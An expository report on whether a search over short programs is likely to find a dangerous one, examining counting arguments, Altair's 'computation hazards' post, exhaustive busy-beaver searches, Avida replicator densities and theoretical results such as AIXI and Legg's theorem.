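# Whether a search over short programs is likely to find a dangerous one

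## The argument, where it comes from and the terms it needs

Program search produces software without a person writing it. A computer proposes candidate programs, tests each one and keeps those that do well. Most candidates run without anyone reading them first, so it is reasonable to ask whether the search could find a program that does serious harm.

One common argument that program search is safe is based on the number of possible programs. In the vastness version, there are so many programs, even at a few hundred lines, that a blind search would almost never find any particular dangerous one. In the smallness version, programs are kept so short that there are few of them, and each can do too little to be dangerous.

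The vastness and smallness versions are in tension. A looser length limit enlarges the space, which strengthens the vastness version and weakens the smallness version, and a tighter limit does the reverse. Anyone who relies on both has to show that no length is both long enough for dangerous programs to exist and short enough for a search to find them.

### Altair's "computation hazards"

Both versions appear, in a few sentences each, in *Computation Hazards* (Altair, 2012), a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Altair collected ideas already circulating on the forum and defined a computation hazard as "a large negative consequence that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation". The main example was a program that models people so accurately that the simulated people suffer, but Altair also had in mind programs that pursue goals and do damage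 outside the computer. Altair reasoned that a large computation runs many different algorithms (the procedures that programs carry out), that many algorithms are hazards, and that a larger computation is therefore more likely to run a hazardous one.

Altair then narrowed the worry, calling it "intuitively clear" that no eight-bit program could be a hazard on a normal computer. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so only 256 such programs exist. Altair also argued that no computer can run most algorithms, because there are too many, and that if hazards are rare, even a very large computation is unlikely to find one without guidance.

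That leaves two categories of computation to worry about. The first is computations that run most algorithms, such as a literal implementation of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme from 1964 that tests every possible hypothesis against the data. The second is computations that are particularly likely to run hazardous algorithms. Altair's example is a predictor, a program that forecasts what comes next. If someone asks it what a certain engineer will do if offered a contract, the easiest way to find the answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind. The predictor may therefore run a simulated mind even if such minds are very rare among all algorithms.

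The post contains no calculation, and readers objected to this. One commenter doubted that brute force could ever get through 10^1000 possibilities, even with the whole galaxy turned into computing hardware. That number is about 2^3322, which is the number of different texts of about 415 characters at 8 bits each. So even with that much hardware, blind enumeration would get no further than programs of roughly ten lines. Altair conceded that the "runs most algorithms" category was unrealistic and of mostly philosophical interest. The same commenter added that any search feasible to run must be selective about what it tries, and that the danger then comes from how it selects. This is the best point in the thread, and it is the source of most of the difficulty with the vastness version.

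The smallness version held up less well. Another reader replied that the eight-bit claim was not clear, and Altair admitted to having no idea how small a program can be before it has moral status, so an intuition about eight-bit programs doesn't establish a threshold at eight hundred bits. A very short program can also run for a very long time, and the commenter who dismissed brute force thought that an accidental hazard, if there were one, would be a small program of this kind. Altair still listed limiting the size of computations as an obvious safety practice, but noted that the limit would generally keep the program below general intelligence too. A few months later, the LessWrong Wiki's *Computation hazard* (2012) gave similar advice, to keep computations small and simple until there is clear reassurance that they are safe.

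### Programs, searches and what "random" means

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Programmers write it as text called source code, and a computer typically stores each character as eight bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. In this report, a short program has at most a few hundred lines. At forty characters a line, three hundred lines take up 96,000 bits, though the number of bits needed for a given task depends on the programming language.

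A search is any process that proposes programs, tests them and keeps some. For example, a search for a program that sorts numbers might propose a piece of code, run it on a few shuffled lists and keep it if the lists come out in order. An exhaustive search tries every program up to some length. Other searches sample programs from a proposal distribution, which gives the probability of proposing each one. If every program of a given length is equally likely, the search is uniform. If shorter programs get more weight, typically with the weight halving for each extra bit, the proposal distribution is a simplicity prior.

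People often speak of "a random program" without specifying the proposal distribution. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this old problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a random radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disk. The question therefore has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

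The same goes for any counting argument, meaning any inference from the number of possibilities of some kind to the probability that a process produces one of them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that each possible outcome of a random process should get equal probability. Applying this rule to programs amounts to assuming that the search is uniform. Some searches are, but for the others someone has to examine how the search proposes its candidates.

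Last, a dangerous program is one that would cause serious harm if it ran with the access and computing power it actually gets. A script that deletes every file it can reach is dangerous on a hospital server but harmless on an empty, isolated machine. Because danger in this sense depends on the setting as well as the program, nobody can judge it from the code alone.

### Three questions in one

The argument "A blind search would almost never find a dangerous program, so program search is safe" conflates three questions: whether a dangerous short program exists, what share of programs is dangerous, and whether the search someone is actually running reaches one.

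A larger space of programs is more likely to contain a dangerous one. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, and pointed out that a claim of the form "there exists at least one mind such that X" has 2^trillion chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same point with a billion yes-or-no design choices. Both are about minds, but the argument extends easily to programs, and Yampolskiy (2014) begins *The Universe of Minds* by equating all minds with software. A large space doesn't prove that a program with a given ability exists. There are infinitely many programs, yet Alan Turing showed in 1936 that none of them can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The size of the space matters only for things that some program can do, and deleting files is plainly one of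 those.

The density of a behaviour is the share of programs of a given length that show it. We can know that a dangerous program exists and still know almost nothing about the density of dangerous programs. If only one program among 2^1000 is dangerous, the density is 2^-1000. Only experiment or proof can establish the actual density.

The density of dangerous programs determines how likely a search is to find one only if the search samples programs uniformly. The discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives an example. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet mice, dogs and people all have legs, because natural selection does not sample those possibilities uniformly.

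A recent dispute about machine learning involved the same gap. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that no computer could feasibly acquire human-like intelligence by learning from data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof lets the data follow an arbitrary distribution, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. By the same reasoning, it would be infeasible to learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which computers already do. A real learning system has built-in leanings towards some solutions, which may suit the problem even where a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI is feasible, only that nobody has shown it to be infeasible. In the vastness version too, the hopelessness of a blind search doesn't imply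 that a search with leanings would be hopeless.

People also use counting to argue for danger. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, attacks the inference that AI will almost certainly kill everyone because most possible minds would, and compares it with the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein among so many useless ones. Gyges would instead ask which minds current development can reach. The objection also applies to the reassuring inference, so a reader who accepts it against predictions of doom can't then use the rarity of dangerous programs to argue that program search is safe.

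### The expected number of hits

Let q be the probability that one proposal is a dangerous program, and let N be the number of independent proposals. The expected number of hits is Nq. The chance that all N proposals miss is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

When q is small and N is 1/q, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%. With a tenth as many proposals, it is just under 10%, and with ten times as many, a hit is nearly certain.

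Huge numbers are easier to handle as logarithms. The information content of a behaviour is −log2 q, the number of times 1 must be halved to reach q. A behaviour that turns up once in 1,024 proposals has an information content of ten bits, since 1,024 is 2^10. We should expect a hit once log2 N reaches −log2 q, and each extra bit of information content doubles the expected number of tries.

For a uniform search, q equals the density. For any other search, it has to come from that search's own proposal distribution. The right value of q also depends on when a program could do harm. If it could do damage during its trial run, q should count every dangerous proposal. If the trial takes place on an isolated machine and only programs that pass the test get real access, q should count only the dangerous programs that pass.

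Even when q is low, the risk depends on N. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for chatbots, with user queries in place of proposed programs. According to the paper, developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. If a bad answer comes up once in a million queries, a test of a thousand queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a billion queries will produce about a thousand cases.

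The argument doesn't need probabilities for an exhaustive search, because the search is certain to find the shortest dangerous program when it reaches programs of that length. With a billion billion tries (about 2^60), it can test every program of up to 59 bits. The two versions of the argument are therefore compatible for this kind of search if the shortest dangerous program is longer than 59 bits, or about seven characters of ordinary text.

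### One specimen or the whole class

Putting the wrong quantity into q is the easiest way to get a reassuring answer from the formula. For example, a toy computer might run only 20-bit programs, of which there are 2^20, a little over a million. If a program's first eight bits form a certain pattern, the machine wipes its disk and stops, ignoring the other twelve.

Fixing all 20 bits of a disk-wiping program picks out one specimen. A uniform search has a probability of 2^-20 of hitting that specimen on each proposal, so a thousand proposals have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. But twelve of the bits are ignored, so all 4,096 programs that differ only in those bits wipe the disk. For this whole class, q is 2^-8, or 1 in 256. A thousand proposals produce about four disk-wiping programs on average, and the chance of at least one is 98%. The information content is 20 bits for the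 specimen and 8 bits for the class. A thousand proposals are worth about 10 bits, which is enough to make finding some member of the class likely, but far too few to make finding the specimen likely.

Real programs have plenty of ignored bits too. Programmers leave comments in their code, which the computer skips. A single forty-character comment, written with the 95 printable keyboard characters, can take about 10^79 forms, and each form gives a different program with the same behaviour. Anyone who calculates the odds against one exact text of a harmful program counts all these variants as misses. The class of harmful programs also includes those that use other variable names, reach the same result by another method, or do some other serious harm.

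Jones and colleagues met this problem when they measured how often a model gives instructions for making chlorine gas. They could calculate the probability of one fixed sentence with little computation, but they warn that it may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions, because a model can give the same help in many other words. Sampling many answers and checking each for the key ingredient measures that likelihood better but takes far more computation.

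The formula also allows the probability of a hit to differ from one proposal to the next. If q_i is the probability that proposal i is a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − q_i). This holds even for a search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, provided q_i is the probability of a hit on proposal i given that all earlier proposals missed. In such a search, q_i can start out negligible and rise, so a few late proposals may account for nearly all of the risk.

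## How many short programs there are and which dangerous ones are known

The largest computing budget anyone has limits N, the number of proposals a search can make. For an exhaustive search, it also limits how long a program the search can reach. Both limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The count and the budget

A program of 300 lines with 40 characters on each line has 12,000 characters. If each character is one of 96 symbols (the 95 printable keyboard characters and the line break), there are 96^12,000 possible texts, or roughly 10^23,800. Each character carries log2 96 bits, about 6.58, so the whole program comes to about 79,000 bits. The earlier figure of 96,000 bits for a program of this size assumed eight bits of storage per character, which is more than printable text needs.

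The computing used to train a large AI model is a reasonable yardstick for how much a search could use. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, was about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations for one model. Suppose an exhaustive search used that much, and that generating, running and checking each program took 1,000 operations. The search could then test 5 × 10^23 programs, or about 2^79. There are 6 × 10^23 possible texts of twelve characters, so the search would end before it had tried every possibility for the first twelve characters of a 12,000-character program.

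Training runs have probably grown since that estimate, but a larger budget changes very little:

| Budget | Tests | Bits covered | Characters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations, a million per test | 5 × 10^20 | 69 | 10.4 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations, a thousand per test | 5 × 10^23 | 79 | 12.0 |
| A thousand times as much, a thousand per test | 5 × 10^26 | 89 | 13.5 |
| A billion times as much, a thousand per test | 5 × 10^32 | 109 | 16.5 |
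| A billion billion times as much, a thousand per test | 5 × 10^41 | 139 | 21.0 |

The figure of 1,000 operations per test makes the search look easier than it is, since just starting a program on an ordinary computer takes far more than that. The count of 79,000 bits, on the other hand, exaggerates the size of the space, because most strings of characters are not valid programs and many of the rest are essentially duplicates. But even if someone invented a notation in which each character carried only one bit, the 300-line program would have 12,000 bits, and the original budget would cover only the first 79 of them, about two lines.

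The argument that there are too many programs to search is therefore right about a blind search for one particular program of a few hundred lines, and no foreseeable hardware will change that. It does not show that a search is unlikely to find any dangerous program at all, or a dangerous program of twelve characters.

### How far exhaustive search has really got

Mathematicians have run exhaustive searches of this kind, and they stopped near the limit implied by the budget. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu examined every program of up to 84 bits on one simple kind of computer to find out which ones halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. These programs use seven bits per character, so 84 bits is twelve characters.

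They built the programs up one character at a time and dropped any beginning that could not be extended into a valid program. They kept only one standard form of each program, so that renaming a variable did not produce a new candidate. The rules of the language and the removal of duplicates reduced a space of at least 84 bits, or more than 10^25 strings, to about 405 million beginnings, or about 29 bits. They then ran each complete candidate for up to 100 instructions and proved that any program still running at that point would run forever. The proofs were the bottleneck. No general method exists for proving that a program never halts, so they called their approach "essentially non-scalable".

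The best-known project of this kind uses Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer. A Turing machine has a strip of tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It also has a small number of internal states, and a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state for each combination of state and symbol. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps a machine with n states can take on a blank tape and still halt, which is called the nth busy beaver value.

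A machine with five states has ten entries in its table, and each entry can be filled in 21 ways. That makes 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) that the longest run among those that halt is 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that achieves it in 1989, but proving that no other halting machine runs longer took another 35 years.

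The proof cuts the number of machines to consider from 16.7 trillion to 181,385,789, a factor of about 92,000. It starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it, so machines that differ only in entries they never use, or in the names of their states, count as one. As with the ignored bits on the toy computer described earlier, most of the apparent variety makes no difference to behaviour.

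A series of programs called deciders then sorted the machines into those that halt and those that don't. The first decider runs each machine for a limited number of steps and checks whether it halts or falls into a repeating pattern, which settled about 97% of the cases. The second settled another six million by looking for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and that no step of the machine leaves. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. More elaborate versions of this method settled about 6,600 others, and the collaboration ran 183 slow machines until they halted.

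None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so people had to write a separate proof for each. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, which no computer could reach by running it step by step. Nobody had managed to classify another, Skelet #17, until *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proved that it never halts. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, has since verified the whole result. The check takes about 45 minutes on a laptop.

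### Why six states resists

There are 25^12 six-state machines, or about 6 × 10^16. The budget above allows far more tests than that, 5 × 10^23, so the size of the space isn't the obstacle. Removing duplicates leaves about 33 billion machines, and Blanchard and colleagues report that all but about 1,214 of those have been settled.

For some of the remaining machines, deciding whether they halt is equivalent to solving a hard problem in mathematics. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A rough probability estimate makes this extremely unlikely, but nobody knows how to prove that it never happens. Other six-state machines do halt, but only after a very long time. The current record is more than 2↑↑↑5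 steps. That number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, and the number of twos in it is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value. They are half joking, since an expert predicted the same about the fifth value in 1990.

The busy beaver problem also came up in the discussion under *Computation Hazards*. The commenter who dismissed brute force wondered whether Altair was worried about "5- or 6-state machines", because a brute-force search would take too long to ever get as far as seven states. A literal implementation of Solomonoff induction has to find out what every program eventually does, and the time this takes grows as fast as the busy beaver values.

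The commenter was right about a search that needs a final answer about every machine, and six states may already be too many for one. But a practical search gives each candidate a time limit. There are about 3 × 10^20 seven-state machines, and the budget is easily large enough to run each of them for a thousand steps. Such a search misses whatever happens after the limit. The commenter accepted that workable approximations exist, but argued that they would avoid the small, long-running programs where an accidental hazard was most likely. If so, a time limit protects against this kind of hazard, as does any scheme that gives slow programs less weight.

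Altair replied that the busy beaver function had nothing to do with the probability of simulating people, since a program could have moral status whether or not it halts.

The same work on small machines also shows a limit on how well anyone could sort short programs into safe and dangerous ones. A 25-state machine, which takes about 333 bits to specify, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that runs this machine and wipes the disk if it halts is harmless on a computer with unlimited time if and only if the conjecture is true. For one machine with 748 states, or about 17,000 bits, the behaviour cannot be determined from the usual axioms of set theory, provided they are consistent. That is well below the 79,000 bits of a 300-line program.

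In practice, though, computers have limited time, and only the harm a program can do within that time matters. In principle, someone could check for such harm by running the program for the same length of time in a copy of its surroundings. This avoids the undecidable cases, but the copy has to be faithful, and the check can take as much computation as running the program for real.

### Programs that stop quickly or never halt

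If most programs either stop quickly or never stop, a short trial run should reveal a lot about them. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives a mathematical version of this idea, but proves a weaker result than its title suggests.

Their central argument starts with an N-bit program that halts after exactly t steps. A slightly longer program could run it, count the steps and print t, so t has a short description, of about N bits. But most large numbers have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. An N-bit program that is still running after roughly 2^(2N) steps can therefore stop only at one of the rare later times that have a short description. The share of such times falls towards zero as the period considered gets longer.

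This result concerns the rarity of times and doesn't count programs. To get a probability that a program still running will eventually halt, Calude and Stay assume a prior probability distribution over running times. Any such distribution must give very long times very little weight, so much of the conclusion follows from the assumption. They also note that the answer depends on the computer chosen, and that the threshold becomes impractically large for programs of more than about 100 bits. For a 79,000-bit program, it would be about 2^158,000 steps.

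Counts of actual machines support the title better than the theorem does. Blanchard and colleagues also studied Turing machines with two states and four symbols. Of the 721,337 machines in their list that halt, 720,959 (99.95%) did so within 107 steps. Another 354 needed up to 4,100 steps, and only 24 needed more, with a record of 3,932,964. On the machine that Calude and colleagues studied, every halting program of up to 84 bits stopped within 100 instructions. The shortest program they knew of that runs longer and still halts has 57 characters. Very small programs therefore rarely run for a long time and then halt, but whether this is also true of programs of several hundred lines is an open question.

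Programs that never halt matter just as much for safety. Nearly three quarters of the five-state machines on the list run forever, and about 95% of those fall into a repeating pattern. Altair suggested that a program that repeats with a short period is unlikely to be a person. By that standard, most of these machines seem unlikely to be people, but they could still be harmful in other ways, since a program that keeps copying itself to another computer is also very repetitive.

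### Three known specimens

One example is enough to show that a dangerous short program exists. In the first two cases below, the harm is to computers and networks.

Slammer was a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. It appeared in January 2003 and was reported to be 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits. It exploited a flaw in a widely installed Microsoft database product and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. It carried no instructions to destroy anything, but its copies generated enough traffic to overload networks and knock out services that depended on them.

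Slammer shows that dangerous programs exist well below the limit of a few hundred lines. But its 3,000 bits are 38 times the 79 bits that the budget covers, so an exhaustive search could not reach it. A uniform search over 376-byte strings would find that exact sequence about once in 10^905 tries. The odds of finding some worm of this kind are better, though only an experiment could show how much better. Experimenters have seen self-copying programs arise from random code in simple simulated machines, but those programs didn't have to break into a database.

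A fork bomb is much smaller. One well-known version is a command of about a dozen characters for the shell, the program through which users type instructions to an operating system. It starts copies of itself, which start more copies, until the computer freezes. Restarting usually fixes this, and administrators can prevent it by limiting how many processes a user may start. A fork bomb is a nuisance on a home computer but could be serious on one that monitors patients.

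A dozen characters is about 79 bits, which is where the budget ran out. On a machine without a process limit, an exhaustive search through shell commands would find a fork bomb near the end of its run if each test took only 1,000 operations. If tests took a more realistic number of operations, the search would probably end a character or two short. But some shell commands that delete all of a user's files are shorter than the fork bomb, so the search would reach them long before.

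The shortest dangerous shell command is short enough that someone searching over shell commands on an important machine could find it. This is a serious problem for the argument that short programs are too small to be dangerous.

The third example is a learning program. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, which trains a tiny language model and then generates text with it, in about 200 lines. At forty characters a line, that is some 53,000 bits, well within the limit for a short program. Microgpt is harmless when run on an ordinary computer with a small amount of training text, but it is included here because large chatbots learn by the same general kind of procedure. Their developers need a great deal of extra code to spread the work over thousands of processors. Even so, most of the difference between what microgpt and a large chatbot can do comes from the amount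 of data and computation, and microgpt could be given more of both without becoming longer.

### Length depends on the machine

The fork bomb and Slammer can be so short because their environments already supply most of what they need, so each program's length measures only what it had to add. The fork bomb uses the shell's ability to start processes. Slammer used a flaw in the database and the operating system's ability to send messages across a network. Once an administrator repaired the flaw, the same 376 bytes did nothing to that machine.

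The choice of computer can matter when programs are very short. The shortest program for a task on one general-purpose computer is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest on another. That number is the length of a simulator that lets the first computer run the second's programs. Mathematicians usually treat the difference as minor, and a simulator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a task that needs billions of bits, but it can be longer than a twelve-character program.

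A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, and Calude and Stay give an extreme example. For any program p, however long, one can design a computer that runs p when its input is the single bit 1, and treats any input beginning with 0 as an ordinary program with the 0 removed. This computer can do everything a normal one can, but on it p is only one bit long. Since p could be a worm, Altair's claim that no eight-bit program could be a hazard depends on the qualifier "on a normal computer".

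Real computers have moved in this direction. Programmers rarely write out how to encrypt a file or find the machines on a network, because libraries (collections of ready-made code) contain those procedures and a program can call them in one line. With internet access, a program of perhaps five lines can also send a request in plain English to a large AI model and carry out whatever comes back. The model may have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, but none of them count towards the program's length.

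A length limit therefore restrains a program less when the environment provides more code for it to use. On an isolated machine with no libraries, shell or network, a harmful program would have to contain all the code it needed, and a limit of a few hundred bits might exclude nearly every program worth worrying about. On a developer's laptop, the same limit would allow a shell command that erases the disk.

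### A very short description of a very capable agent

A different objection to the smallness version comes from the theory of general intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its performance across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. This weighting is controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

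Hutter had already described an agent, called AIXI, that scores as high as possible on a measure of this kind. It takes actions a, receives observations o and rewards r, and plans until some final step m. At step k it chooses the action

a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ over o_k, r_k … max over a_m of Σ over o_m, r_m of (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ over p of 2^(−length of p).

The last sum covers every program p that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far and would produce the future ones under consideration. Each is a hypothesis about how the world works, weighted by a simplicity prior. The rest of the formula gives the action with the highest expected total reward across the possible futures, assuming that the agent will make the best choice at every later step.

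The specification fits on a line or two, so a short description is enough to define an agent that is extremely capable in theory. No computer can run this agent, because the last sum includes infinitely many programs and, by Turing's theorem, no general method can tell which of them will ever produce the required output. Hutter also described a bounded version that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps. Its time per decision grows roughly as t × 2^l. With l at 79 bits and t at 1,000 steps, a single decision would use up the budget of 5 × 10^26 operations.

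AIXI is not a dangerous program by the definition used here, because it would do nothing useful with any real amount of computing power. But it does show that shortness alone doesn't prevent a program from being a capable agent. A short program that did something similar with a reasonable amount of computing power could be dangerous, and nobody has shown that such a program exists or that it can't.

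### What Legg's theorem leaves open

One result that appears to support the smallness version is Legg's proof, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), that a powerful general predictor cannot be simple. Here, the complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor guesses each symbol from the ones before it, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

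For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of the symbol it predicts. The predictor therefore gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. This means that a predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n can't have a complexity much below n.

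This restriction is loose for short programs. The theorem does not rule out a 79,000-bit predictor that learns every sequence a program of nearly 79,000 bits can generate. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one that agrees with the data so far. It must contain the exact number of those programs that produce output forever, which nobody has a general way to compute. The predictor exists mathematically, but no one could write it for large n, and it would be far too slow to use.

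The theorem also concerns what a predictor can learn in the worst case. A simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. One example is a block of a million random bits repeated forever. The shortest program for this sequence is about a million bits long, because it has to contain the block. Yet a short predictor that looks for repetition will learn the sequence after seeing the block a few times. It gets the block from the data, which doesn't count towards the predictor's length in Legg's definitions.

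Learning programs like microgpt work in a similar way. The learning code may take up 53,000 bits, while the model it produces can be as large as the computer's memory allows and can contain a lot of information from the training text. Legg's theorem implies that such a learner will fail on some fairly simple sequences, including the one built to contradict its predictions, but not that it will fail on human language, computer code or people's behaviour, which nobody designed to defeat it. A program can also do harm without predicting anything, as Slammer did.

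Legg also concluded that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, powerful predictors exist but a given system of axioms can't prove of any particular one that it is that powerful. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify learning programs by proof. A search that tries out learning programs therefore has to limit data, memory and running time as well as source code, because a short learner can acquire most of its abilities after the search has proposed it.

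## How rare a behaviour is among random programs

Nobody has counted the programs that would spread the way the Slammer worm did, so nobody knows how likely a uniform search is to find one. Researchers who study the origin of life have counted programs with a simpler behaviour, copying themselves. They use these programs, called replicators, as a stand-in for molecules to estimate how likely the first self-copying molecule was to form by chance. Their counts are the best measurements of how rare a fairly complicated behaviour is among random programs, and replicators are far more common than their length would suggest.

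### Length and information content

Adami and LaBar (2015) give an imaginary example in *From Entropy to Information*. Suppose a string of lowercase letters can copy itself if and only if it contains the word "origins". Only one of the 26^7 (about 8 billion) seven-letter strings can then copy itself, so a billion random tries have about a one in eight chance of finding it.

If the strings are 1,000 letters long, there are 26^1,000 of them, or about 10^1,415, but a larger share of them contain the word. It can start at any of 994 positions, and the other 993 letters can be anything, so about one string in 8 million contains it. A random search would therefore need only about a thousandth as many tries, on average, as it would with seven-letter strings.

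In general, let D be the number of symbols in the language and L the length of a program. There are N = D^L programs of that length. If N_e of them show the behaviour, a uniformly random program shows it with probability P = N_e/N. Adami and LaBar define the information content I as

I = −log_D (N_e/N) = L − log_D N_e,

and rearranging this gives

P = D^(−I).

The length no longer appears. I is the information content of a behaviour under a uniform search, as defined earlier, but measured in symbols instead of bits. With an alphabet of 26 symbols, each symbol is worth log2 26, or about 4.7 bits. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) calls the same quantity functional information and uses it for RNA molecules, strings of letters and programs.

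P = D^(−I) is a rearranged definition, so no experiment could refute it. But an experiment can test whether I stays about the same as programs get longer. If it does, the behaviour is about as rare among long programs as among short ones. In the "origins" example, I even falls from 7 letters to about 4.9, because a longer string has more places to put the word.

### Counting replicators in Avida

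Adami and LaBar ran their test in Avida, a simulated computer that biologists use to study evolution. An Avida program is a string of instructions, each chosen from a set of 26. To copy itself, a program has to reserve memory, copy its instructions there one at a time and split off the result. Avida has a single instruction for each of these steps, but a program must still contain them in a working order and repeat the copying step.

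Most Avida experiments start from a hand-written replicator. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) explains that Avida's designers assumed replicators were too rare to find by chance. One standard replicator has 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

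Adami and LaBar tested a billion random 15-instruction programs and found 58 replicators. At the speed assumed in the 50,000-year estimate, that would take one second. A density of 58 per billion implies that there are about 10^14 replicators of 15 instructions, and the 50,000-year estimate counts all but one of them as misses. The information content is about 5.1 instructions, or 24 bits, although the programs are 70.5 bits long. (The designers may have been right at the time, since Avida's instruction set has changed since 1993.)

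The result depends on what counts as a replicator. Adami and LaBar required a program to divide within a time limit and produce offspring that could also reproduce, which ruled out many programs that split into two dead halves. They did not require exact copies. LaBar and colleagues found that the 15-instruction replicators changed when they copied themselves, usually by getting shorter, so requiring exact copies would have left few or none of the 58. Even so, within 1,000 generations of mutation and selection, most of the replicators in their study more than doubled their fitness, which depended on how fast they copied themselves. A program that barely shows a behaviour during a test may therefore show it much more strongly later.

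Longer programs were about as likely to replicate. Adami and LaBar found 106 replicators among a billion programs of 30 instructions, and 17 among 300 million programs of 100 instructions, or about 57 per billion. The density hardly changes between 15 and 100 instructions, although the number of possible programs grows by a factor of about 10^120. Adami and LaBar suggest two small, opposing effects. A longer program has more places where the copying code can sit, but also more places where a stray instruction can break it. If one instruction stops replication wherever it occurs, a replicator must exclude it at every position, so the information needed to specify a replicator grows with length.

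Among very short programs, length matters a great deal. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, or one in 228 million. They found none among the 8 billion programs of seven instructions, and Adami and LaBar had already found none at lengths five and six. A limit of seven instructions, or 33 bits, therefore rules out replicators in Avida completely. The smallness version of the argument holds at that limit but fails at eight instructions.

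C G and Adami (2021) found 36,171 replicators among 5.4 trillion programs of nine instructions, or one in 150 million (*Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*). *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) puts the information in these replicators at about 64% of their length. The same calculation gives 34% for replicators of 15 instructions and 5% for those of 100.

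Replicators are also unevenly spread. All 914 contain the same three instructions, which reserve memory, copy and split. When C G and colleagues linked every pair of replicators that differ in a single instruction, they found 41 clusters. Twenty of these contain a single program each, while 13 large clusters hold almost 96% of the replicators.

The density near a known replicator can be far higher than the average. There are 225 ways to change one instruction in a nine-instruction program. For the most robust replicator that C G and Adami found, 74 of those changes (about one in three) produce another replicator, while for the most fragile, none do. A search that modifies its earlier finds therefore has quite different odds from the overall one in 150 million, which applies to a search that starts afresh with every proposal.

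### Better odds from symbol frequencies

A search can also improve its odds without learning from one proposal to the next. Adami and LaBar give the example of a typewriter that produces letters at the frequencies of English text. This raises the expected number of times "origins" appears in a billion seven-letter tries from about 0.12, when all letters are equally likely, to 1.5. They ran the billion tries and got the word twice.

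They then did the same for Avida, counting how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators and drawing new 15-instruction programs at those frequencies, with each instruction chosen independently. A billion tries produced 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many as before. The rarity fell from 24 bits to 16.

The formula for the expected gain is D^(L(1 − H)), where H is the entropy of the frequencies with which the search draws the symbols. H is 1 if all symbols are equally likely and smaller if the search favours some. Here H was 0.91, which gives an expected gain of about 81. The real gain was three times larger, probably because the formula leaves out how instructions work together and assumes that every position in the program has the same mix of instructions.

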